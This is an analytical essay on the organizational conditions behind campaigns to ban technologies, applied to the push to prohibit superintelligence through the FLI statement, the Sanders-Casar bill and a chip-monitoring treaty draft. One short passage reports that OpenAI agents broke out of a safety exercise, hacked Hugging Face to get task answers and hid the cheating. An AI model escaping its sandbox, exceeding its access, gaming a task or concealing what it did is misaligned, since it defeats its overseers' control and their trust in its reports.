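# What organizational conditions let campaigns to ban a technology succeed or stall, and what a campaign against superintelligence would need

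## What a campaign to ban a technology is and how researchers explain its success

A prohibition campaign is an organized effort to stop a technology, or a defined use of it, rather than only regulate it. Since the 1950s, campaigns have targeted technologies including nuclear weapons and tests, landmines, genetically modified crops and human cloning. Their methods have included marches, scientists' letters, boycotts, lobbying legislators and helping diplomats draft treaties. Some won treaties, while others got little more than a sympathetic hearing. Sociologists and political scientists have argued for half a century about why these results differ. Since 2023, the question has also applied to a movement to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

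Bans, moratoriums and regulations differ in when developers may go ahead. Under a regulation, a developer who meets the stated standard may go ahead. Under a moratorium, nobody may go ahead until a stated date arrives or a stated condition is met. A ban also stops everyone, but it has no built-in end, so anyone who wants to lift it has to win a second political fight. In practice, a licensing rule that no applicant can satisfy works as a ban, and so does a moratorium whose condition is never met.

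### The demand to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to work on extreme risks from technology, released the movement's best-known demand, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025. Its signatories want a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. It would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

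The organizers clearly wanted an unusual mix of signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry. It also lists Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, so at least one signatory has run a successful treaty campaign.

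Published counts of the statement's signatures disagree. Its own website showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 that came through the petition group Ekō. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site had given 134,015 for the same text. The institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures in the month of the launch. If the lower count is right, the statement drew nearly all its support in a few days of press coverage and has grown little since. If the higher count is right, support has roughly doubled since the launch month.

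Readers of the sentence disagree about what kind of demand it is. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), uses "ban", while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* uses "moratorium". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which would make it a regulation. By the definitions above, the text is a moratorium with conditions and no date, though it uses the vocabulary of a ban. Russell's reading is defensible only if one expects the safety condition to be met fairly soon. The loose wording probably helped persuade both Bannon and Rice to sign, and it means that signing commits nobody to a particular law. The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*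 defends the vagueness. It treats the sentence as a way to make it common knowledge that nobody should, under present conditions, take steps likely to bring about superintelligence, and considers that worth doing even without a concrete policy.

The institute had made a narrower demand in March 2023, when it asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Open Letters* lists that letter with 31,810 signatures. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it. The 2025 text targets a result that no company had yet produced, rather than an easily identified activity, so a lab could continue its current work and claim to comply.

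The institute published a national US poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on the basis of the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want to get to superintelligence first. The 64% figure is relevant to the campaign's demand, but it comes from a poll that the campaign itself released.

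Two later texts take up the demand, one of them in a weaker form. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which unions, Christian groups and AI-safety organizations endorsed in March, covers topics from off-switches to honest marketing. Stop the Race to Replace Humans invites people to sign a version of it in *Say No To Reckless AI*, and that version repeats the superintelligence prohibition almost word for word as one clause among many. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, online video creators with a combined 300 million subscribers ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which is neither a ban nor a moratorium, since development continues during a slowdown.

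### Five levels of success

Whether a campaign succeeded depends on how one defines success. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson distinguished acceptance, where officials come to treat a group as a legitimate voice, from new advantages, where the people it represents gain something. A finer scale is useful for prohibition campaigns.

1. Attention: the press covers the demand and the public knows of it.
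2. Access to decision-makers: officials hear the campaigners and put the demand on an agenda, as a bill, a hearing or a round of talks.
3. A formal promise: a government, a legislature, a company or a profession commits itself publicly, with no legal penalty for going back on its word.
4. A binding rule: a law or treaty forbids the activity to those whom it covers.
5. A halt that lasts: the activity stops, and stays stopped when governments change and the technology gets cheaper.

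A campaign can skip levels. European governments, for example, stopped approving genetically modified crops for years without passing a law against them. A campaign can also reach a high level among the wrong people. A treaty that bound every country except those with leading AI labs would count as a binding rule but would not stop those labs. The table below therefore specifies who each level applies to where this isn't straightforward. The campaign against superintelligence has reached the attention level and, through a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is beginning to reach the access level.

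| Campaign | Main years | Demand | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 1954–1963 | End nuclear weapons tests | 5, in part: US, Soviet and British tests above ground ended; tests underground went on |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980–1984 | US and Soviet halt to testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | 3, weakly: a House resolution without legal force |
| Landmines | 1992–1997 | End use, production, stockpiling and trade of antipersonnel mines | 4, for the states that joined |
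| Nuclear ban treaty | 2007–2017 | Make nuclear weapons illegal for all states | 4, but no nuclear-armed state joined |
| Killer robots | 2012– | Forbid weapons that choose and attack targets without human control | 2: UN talks since 2014 |
| Genetically modified crops (Europe) | 1996– | Keep them out of fields and food | 5, in most of Europe, largely without a formal ban |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–1976 | Pause some gene-splicing experiments until scientists could assess the hazards | 3: scientists kept a voluntary pause, then resumed under guidelines |
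| Human cloning | 1997–2005 | Forbid the birth of cloned humans | 5 so far: national bans, no world treaty, no confirmed birth |
| Germline editing | 2015– | No babies from gene-edited embryos, at least for now | 4, in many countries; a Chinese scientist announced births in 2018 |

### Four theories of why movements win

In 1977, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out resource mobilization theory, which holds that movements rise and succeed according to the money, staff, skills and networks they can gather. These resources often come from "conscience constituents", people who fund a cause without standing to gain from it directly. The theory challenged the then common idea that people rebel when they become angry enough, because McCarthy and Zald thought there was nearly always enough anger. If they are right, a campaign needs an organization that can raise money and keep going when its issue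 is out of the news, and its growth should depend more on its resources than on the size of the danger. Repeated wins by poor, thinly staffed campaigns over rich opponents would count against the theory, as would mass protests that began before any organization existed to call for them.

Biotech companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and farmers there went on planting genetically modified crops. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a survey of protests against technologies, compares that spending with the companies' defeat in Europe by opponents of the crops. For Europe itself, Harrison cites only a single Monsanto advertising campaign of $5 million, so spending and outcome match better than the comparison suggests.

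Political opportunity theory explains a campaign's success by conditions outside the movement. Doug McAdam, writing in 1982 about the Black civil rights struggle, and later Sidney Tarrow pointed to features of the political system such as divided elites, a new ally in office, or an election that makes a small bloc of voters valuable. On this view, a campaign needs such an opening and enough readiness to use it, so a group with the same budget and message should do much better after the opening than before. Wins against a united government with no election in sight would be evidence against the theory. A known weakness is that a historian who knows a campaign won can always find an opening in the preceding year, so a fair test requires identifying the opening independently of the result.

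David Snow and Robert Benford drew attention to the persuasion that both accounts take for granted. In a 1988 article, they divided framing into three tasks: saying what is wrong and who is to blame, saying what should be done, and giving people a reason to take part. The theory predicts that a campaign will recruit people if its frame fits their experience, and that a campaign about an equally serious problem will not if it is badly framed. Harrison's reading of the record fits this prediction. Opponents of genetically modified crops talked more about injustice and a named villain ("Monsatan") than about probabilities of harm, and the fight over a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight became a story of Indigenous groups against a rich American university. It would count against the theory if the same frame produced a mass movement in one country and nothing in a similar one, or if a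 frame had majority support in every poll but moved nobody to act.

Edwin Amenta and his colleagues developed the theory of political mediation largely from the Townsend Plan, a huge American movement of the 1930s for old-age pensions. In their account, protest changes policy mainly in combination with allies in office and favourable public opinion. The effect of mobilization therefore depends on the setting. Where officials are already sympathetic, a modest show of support may be enough, but where they are hostile, a movement has to threaten their seats. The theory would be wrong if equally large movements got equally far with and without allies, or if friendly governments did just as much where no movement existed. Harrison's account of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases once common in spray cans, fits the theory. Scientists advising US agencies pressed for a strict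 treaty from inside while Friends of the Earth organized boycotts outside, and in Britain the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation.

Practitioners tend to combine these explanations. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence essay by a member of the protest research group Social Change Lab, lists five ingredients of a movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political opportunities. It finds most of them in short supply for AI and describes the public as more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. The list is a sensible checklist for organizers but a weak explanation, because any failure can be attributed to whichever ingredient was scarcest. The theories are most useful where they give different advice. If McCarthy and Zald are right, a campaign with no allies in government should use the time to hire and raise funds.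 Amenta's work implies that the same campaign will achieve little with its money until it gains allies or becomes able to unseat opponents.

### Why causes are hard to establish

Nobody can rerun the 1980s without the nuclear freeze. Harrison's survey is useful here because it faces the difficulty with numbers. For each case he estimates

Δ = P(outcome | protests) − P(outcome | no protests),

the number of percentage points by which protest raised the chance of what happened. "Protest" is broad here and includes open letters and public advocacy.

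| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| UK's stronger emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of SCoPEx, Harvard's sunlight-reflection experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Arms treaties that followed it | 5–15 |
| End of SPICE, a British sunlight-reflection experiment | 10–30 |
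| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter world rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden drops its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |

Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but he did not derive them statistically, and they are best read as one careful person's guesses. He discloses that he spent two to four hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests. The pattern across the estimates is more interesting than any single figure. In both cases where he rates a national and an international outcome, nuclear arms and CFCs, the international estimate is much lower. A worldwide halt to superintelligence would be an international outcome, so it belongs with the lower estimates.

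The measure is also easy to misread, because a ten-point increase can mean that protest raised the probability of an outcome from 2% to 12% or from 85% to 95%. If protest never backfires, it made the difference in five out of six cases where the outcome occurred in the first situation, but in only about one out of ten in the second. Harrison does not give the starting probabilities, so his figures don't show how much credit the protesters deserve.

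His choice of cases also limits what can be concluded. He looked for technologies that had been restrained and where protest might have helped, which was reasonable because he wanted to answer the claim that nobody has ever said no. These cases show that restraint is possible, but without the failed campaigns they can't show how often campaigns succeed or what separates winners from losers. Suppose that ten of a hundred campaigns win, and that famous scientists led nine of those ten. If famous scientists also led 81 of the ninety losers, campaigns with a famous scientist won no more often than those without one, but a study of the winners alone would miss this. The nine campaigns in the table above have the same bias, even though several of them stalled, because campaigns become famous partly by making progress. Gamson avoided it by sampling 53 American protest groups from the historical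 record, including failures. Nobody seems to have done the same for campaigns against technologies.

Governments and companies sometimes have their own reasons to give up a technology, so a campaign against it may not deserve all the credit when it is abandoned. Sweden's leaders doubted that a small nuclear arsenal would deter anyone and wanted to spend the money on the welfare state. Kazakhstan had American funds and technical help for dismantling its nuclear weapons. The chemical company DuPont came to see that a worldwide rule on CFCs would create a market for its substitutes. Harrison reports all three cases, along with one he set aside, the American project to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which ended mainly because of rising costs and poor commercial prospects.

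Shared causes make it harder to tell whether protest changed policy. The Fukushima meltdown of 2011 led Germans to protest and also gave Angela Merkel's government a reason to reconsider nuclear power, so protest and policy would have changed together even if neither had influenced the other. The same problem arises more generally if, as political opportunity theory holds, people protest more when they sense that a government is ready to yield. Large protests will then tend to come just before concessions that were already likely.

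Researchers can also give a campaign too little credit. The SPICE team postponed its test in September 2011 partly because it expected opposition from campaign groups, and the best-known open letter against the project came out later the same day. The project's lead scientist afterwards blamed the test's cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent. A researcher who counted only the pressure that arrived before the decision would miss any effect of the pressure the team expected. Records of what officials and scientists feared at the time, where they survive, are better evidence of a campaign's influence than the size of its protests.

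## What exactly is to be banned, and how compliance could be checked

A halt lasts only if somebody can tell whether the activity has stopped. This was fairly easy with nuclear tests, at least above ground, because an explosion is unambiguous. Superintelligence has no such obvious sign, so the campaign against it has trouble forming a demand, which is the first thing any campaign needs.

A campaign's demand has to recruit people, most of whom will give it a few seconds of thought, so it should be short and stay the same for years. If the campaign gets as far as a statute or a treaty, courts also need a definition that separates the guilty from the innocent, and inspectors need a way to detect violations. Such definitions are long, and lawmakers have to revise them as the technology changes. Earlier campaigns handled this conflict in different ways. The landmine campaign refused all exceptions,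 so its demand could fit both on a placard and in a treaty article. The American nuclear freeze campaign used a slogan that millions could repeat but that left most of the details open. In 1963, the governments negotiating a nuclear test ban narrowed it to the explosions they could monitor.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released the full bill on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that Britain has a bill with the same aim.

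The American bill combines a ban, a moratorium and a regulation. Its ban on developing or deploying superintelligence is permanent, which makes it stricter than the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

The moratorium covers "advanced AI". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the cutoff as 10^25 training operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies could then develop or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban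 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a cabinet-level department with a board of expert advisers. Its staff would monitor leading systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. People who broke or evaded the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

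The bill's sponsors base their case partly on promises companies have already made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if a model outran their safeguards. These are formal promises on the previous section's scale of success, and the bill would replace them with a binding rule.

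The condition for ending the pause looks like a weak point because it lets the president control how long the pause lasts. An administration that disliked the law could fill the department's posts quickly and publish lenient rules. One that neglected the law could leave the posts empty and unintentionally prolong the pause for years. Donald Trump told the United Nations in the week of the bill's release that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so lenient rules are more likely under the current president.

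Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group one might expect to support the bill, did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

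The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It seems to have had no hearing or vote since. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### What the definition would catch

Within three weeks, the sponsors described their target in at least four ways. In a post on X, Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued the same day is much broader. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems that could devise and carry out a way to disempower humanity,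 including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The accompanying press release adds systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. By September 23, Stan reports, the bill's text covered only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The change from "match or exceed" to "beat" decides whether products already on sale are legal. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that performs at human level across cognitive domains. Because "match" requires only human-level performance, Brockman's description came close to the wording of the summary's prohibition.

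The outcome of the case would depend on which human the court uses for comparison. The strongest public models of late 2026 program, translate, do mathematics and sit professional exams better than a typical adult, which is a broad range in any ordinary sense of the phrase. If the court compares them with a typical adult, Astra and its main rivals would be illegal from the day the law took effect. OpenAI would also have to withdraw Astra from sale, because the summary forbids deployment as well as development. OpenAI would have a defense if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field. It could list the kinds of work that specialists still do better, and the prosecution could list the kinds that Astra does better. The summary doesn't specify how long either list would have to be for a jury to decide the case.

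The wording about easy modification extends the uncertainty to weaker models. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are free to download, other people can retrain it or give it new tools, and its publisher can't know in advance how capable it will become.

The disempowerment clause probably covers no system now on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to the task they had been set. That is alarming, but far short of overthrowing a government. Lawyers could argue for years over whether it would count as an ability to "undermine" one, and nobody can run an experiment to settle whether a system could disempower humanity.

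Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, so by that description deception alone would make them illegal. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Banning the precursors themselves would outlaw nearly every leading model, whereas only requiring officials to watch for them would let companies keep their models on sale.

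| Test | Astra and comparable public models |
|---|---|
| Matches a typical adult in a broad range of tasks | Already illegal |
| Matches the best specialists in a broad range of tasks | Disputed |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (text of September 23) | Disputed |
| Could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | Probably legal, with no safe way to test it |
| Shows a precursor such as deceiving people | Already illegal, if the bill bans precursors outright |

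A definition this loose would be tolerable in a law that only required testing, and Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 is close to that. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, which would look for systems that combine three features: long autonomous operation in open-ended settings, human-level performance across most domains, and the potential to modify themselves to get around human control. Wrongly flagging a system under Hawley's definition would waste some of an evaluator's time, but the same mistake by a prosecutor under the Sanders-Casar bill could send someone to prison. American courts strike down criminal laws that leave ordinary people guessing about what they may do. Everyday usage won't help courts settle the meaning of "superintelligence" either, since Trump has said he will use the word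 for AI in general because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

Even a perfect definition of a banned ability would apply too late to prevent a system from being built, because developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. The department's duty to supervise the destruction of superintelligence is sensible, but it implies that the ban may work only after a system exists. To stop a system before then, a law has to limit something that people can measure earlier. Sanders had already tried this in March 2026 with a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. Legisletter's *Bill seeks sweeping AI data center freeze* (2026) notes that the bill's definition rests partly on whether a site exceeds 20 megawatts. An inspector can check that with a meter, but electricity is only a stand-in for what worries people.

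### Verifying a treaty through chips and training runs

The most detailed plan for checking a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the superintelligence statement and work out what enforcing it would involve. Their draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, so enforcement would not require recognizing superintelligence. The plan relies on the fact that leading models need thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

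1. The United States and China form an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they can, with a technical body to coordinate inspections.
2. The coalition sets limits. Training runs above 10^24 operations are illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free.
3. Governments find the chips that already exist. They use supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, data on power consumption, whistleblowers, and inspections that one party can demand of another.
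4. They follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them.
5. Owners of large clusters bring them under monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody may keep more computing power together than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025.
6. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over some of this work.
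7. For approved runs of medium size, inspectors also check that developers use only permitted methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.
8. Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Against violators they begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to disrupt the project by other means.

The other steps depend on finding the chips, since inspectors can't check how a chip is used if they don't know where it is. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

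The 16-chip limit looks arbitrary, but a rough calculation shows what it achieves. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they manage about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, and the time to reach the illegal level is

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

The same machines would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore easily carry out a run that needed approval, but a prohibited run would take too long to be useful. Lower-precision arithmetic would roughly halve both figures.

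The draft is much stricter than the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

| Operations in training | Draft agreement | Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Free |
| 10^24 to 10^25 (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B) | Illegal | Free |
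| Above 10^25 | Illegal | Paused until the department sets rules |

Both limits lose force as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes N operations to train today, an equally able one will take

N ÷ 3^t

after t years. By the start of 2027, then, a developer could match the original DeepSeek-R1 with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, less than half the draft's limit. In a little over four years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce what a run of 10^26 produces now. The chip limit decays just as fast. After two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start, and inspectors who wanted the same assurance would have to look for individual chips. Eventually they would have to look at home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt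 that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps that an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Another such idea could give inspectors very little warning.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, because a better algorithm may begin as a page of notes, without the building and power use that make a data center detectable. The plan relies on there being only thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this work, whom governments could interview and colleagues could report. That was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes less so as AI systems take over more of the research, because the number of human experts is then a poor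 measure of how much research is going on.

Another weakness is that the draft mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run, governments would need far more invasive controls. They make a similar concession about "reasoning" models, which improve by spending more computing on each answer and so depend less on giant training runs. They judged the plan technically sufficient as of November 2025. If Brockman was even roughly right about Astra ten months later, a coalition that adopted the text unchanged might be acting too late.

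A government could also abandon the agreement openly and, because the chips would still exist, quickly start a large training run, leaving other countries little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories would give them perhaps a decade, but it would also end uses that the draft is meant to protect, and Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise. A pause by one country wouldn't be enough either. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Casar acknowledged hearing from the tech industry and others that a mandatory domestic pause should wait for an international agreement, and this estimate supports their objection. Six months of delay might still help negotiators, but it is too short for the domestic part of the bill to achieve the goal in its title.

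### Whether a movement can change its demand

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay from September 2025, that a mass movement may be the wrong way to demand a threshold if the right one changes every year or two. Leicht reasons that people join a movement because of a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge its progress by whether it gets what it demanded, so changing the demand feels like betrayal and starts fights. But useful AI policy depends on facts that keep changing, such as how close Chinese companies are to catching up and how much of a model's ability comes from training rather than from computing at the time of use. Leicht cites a pause at the level of GPT-4 and training thresholds around 10^25 operations as demands that had already become unworkable.

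Other movements can change their demands because they have a visible measure of progress. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits and check the number of deaths to see whether they were still succeeding. An AI safety movement has no such measure, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects such a movement to cling to outdated demands or drift towards more popular grievances, and in either case to let politicians satisfy it with regulation that does little for safety. Leicht prefers narrow groups that each represent a specific constituency, such as Encode, which paired youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material.

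PauseAI, which began in 2023 and campaigns for an international treaty to pause advanced AI, has a reply to this kind of objection. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026) calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and says the organization would back a better instrument if one emerged. But da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", because people will not rally behind a hedged list of policy options. They see the movement's larger contribution as building a body of voters who care about catastrophic risk and make any serious safety policy easier to pass. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They argue that policy specialists can supply the details, while a politician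 reads letters from voters mainly as a sign of how many people care and how much.

The bill supports Leicht's claim that policy demands go out of date. A year after the essay listed thresholds of about 10^25 operations among the outdated demands, Sanders and Casar chose that number for their pause. It would still stop the largest new training runs, but each year more capable models could be trained below it. The bill is weaker evidence that movements can't change their demands, since two legislators picked the figure. The Future of Life Institute went from a six-month pause in 2023 to an open-ended prohibition in 2025 without any visible revolt, but people who signed a letter once have little reason to feel betrayed. A much better test would be to ask members who had marched for a pause for three years to march for something else, which nobody seems to have done.

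Leicht also wrote that the movement had no goal as large and simple as Brexit, which had united people who wanted it for very different reasons. The superintelligence statement supplied one a month later. It contains no threshold, so better algorithms can't make it obsolete, but the lack of a threshold also makes it useless as law on its own.

PauseAI's evidence that a constituency helps any serious policy is largely one politician's request. Leicht provides a better example. In 2025 public hostility to AI companies helped persuade 99 senators to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, though hardly any of the hostile citizens had organized around that question. General support for regulation did carry over to a particular vote. Leicht's explanation is that senators believed the anger was spontaneous, and that visible organizing would have spoiled the effect. The vote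 can't settle that, since it shows only what happened without much organizing. It was also a vote to block something, and the same coalition might well have split over what to enact. Steinhauser's response to the Sanders-Casar bill is a small example of such a split, in which a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence held back from supporting a specific proposal.

Campaigners could keep most of both arguments by fixing the goal and leaving the numbers adjustable. They would demand that nobody build superintelligence, and a technical body would lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues already allow for thresholds to change after their agreement takes effect, and the Sanders-Casar bill would give its department the power to make rules. But supporters would then have to judge whether a new threshold was still consistent with the demand, and Leicht is right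 that they have nothing like road deaths to go by. As a rough substitute, governments could use a chip-monitoring system to publish how many chips their inspectors had located and the size of the year's largest training run, provided they adjusted the second figure each year to account for better algorithms.

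## Members, local chapters, staff and discipline

A campaign that lowers its thresholds every year has to explain each change to its supporters and persuade them to stay. To do that, it needs members it can reach, people with the time to reach them, and a way to settle arguments. The best data don't clearly show that campaigns with these things do better, and sociologists have argued over those data since 1980.

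### Gamson's 53 groups and Goldstone's objection

The data come from Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest*, which covers 53 groups that challenged somebody in power between 1800 and 1945. Gamson drew the groups at random from a list of hundreds, and coders used historical sources to answer a long questionnaire about each. They counted a group as accepted if its opponent came to consult or negotiate with it, and as having won new advantages if it got most or all of what it had asked for. Fuller reports in a review of research on nonviolent action that 49% of the groups won new advantages. About four in ten won both acceptance and new advantages, and about as many won neither. A few won only acceptance, which Gamson called co-optation.

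Organized groups did better. About two-thirds of the groups with a single center of power won new advantages, against about a third of the decentralized ones. Bureaucratic groups, meaning those with a written constitution, a membership list and several levels of officers, won roughly 60% of the time and the others roughly 40%. Factional splits were most strongly associated with failure. About a fifth of the groups that split won new advantages, compared with about 70% of those that held together. Gamson argued that bureaucracy keeps people assigned to tasks and ready to act, while central authority settles quarrels before they become splits. Groups that wanted to replace or destroy their opponents hardly ever won.

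Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the same data in a 1980 article, "The Weakness of Organization", and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Part of his argument is that if groups that want to destroy their opponents are also badly organized, organization will look helpful even when it does nothing. Suppose that 60 moderate groups win two-thirds of the time and 40 radical ones win a tenth of the time, whatever their structure. If 30 of the moderates and 10 of the radicals are bureaucratic, the bureaucratic groups will win 21 times out of 40 (53%) and the rest 23 times out of 60 (38%). The gap of about 14 points comes entirely from the groups' goals.

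Goldstone found that once he took goals into account, bureaucracy and centralization made no detectable difference to whether or when a group won. Wins tended to come during national crises such as wars and depressions, and their timing otherwise looked random.

Gamson replied in the same journal, disputing how Goldstone had reclassified some of the groups and their results. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful can make an effect disappear. R. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalyzed the data in 1992 and reached a conclusion somewhere between the two. In their analysis, groups did best if they avoided factional splits and did not try to displace their opponents.

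The sample is simply too small to settle much more than that. If 53 groups divide into two nearly equal halves, and about half the groups in each win, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

2 × √(0.25/26 + 0.25/27) ≈ 0.27,

or 27 percentage points. The advantage of bureaucratic groups falls inside that margin and the advantage of centralized groups only just outside it, even before anyone adjusts for goals. The gap for factional splits, nearly 50 points, is well outside. Even that gap may exaggerate the harm of splitting, because members of a losing group have more to quarrel about.

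If Goldstone is right, a campaign against superintelligence should focus less on its structure and more on lasting until a crisis comes. If a useful crisis has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, a group that lasts two years has a 19% chance of seeing one, and a group that lasts ten years has a 65% chance. Staff and routines help a group last, which favors organization, but the effect is probably small, because otherwise Goldstone should have found that organized groups won more often. The AI campaign also has less time than most of Gamson's groups had. Winning a pension ten years late still helps people, but a ban may be worthless if it arrives after a company has built superintelligence.

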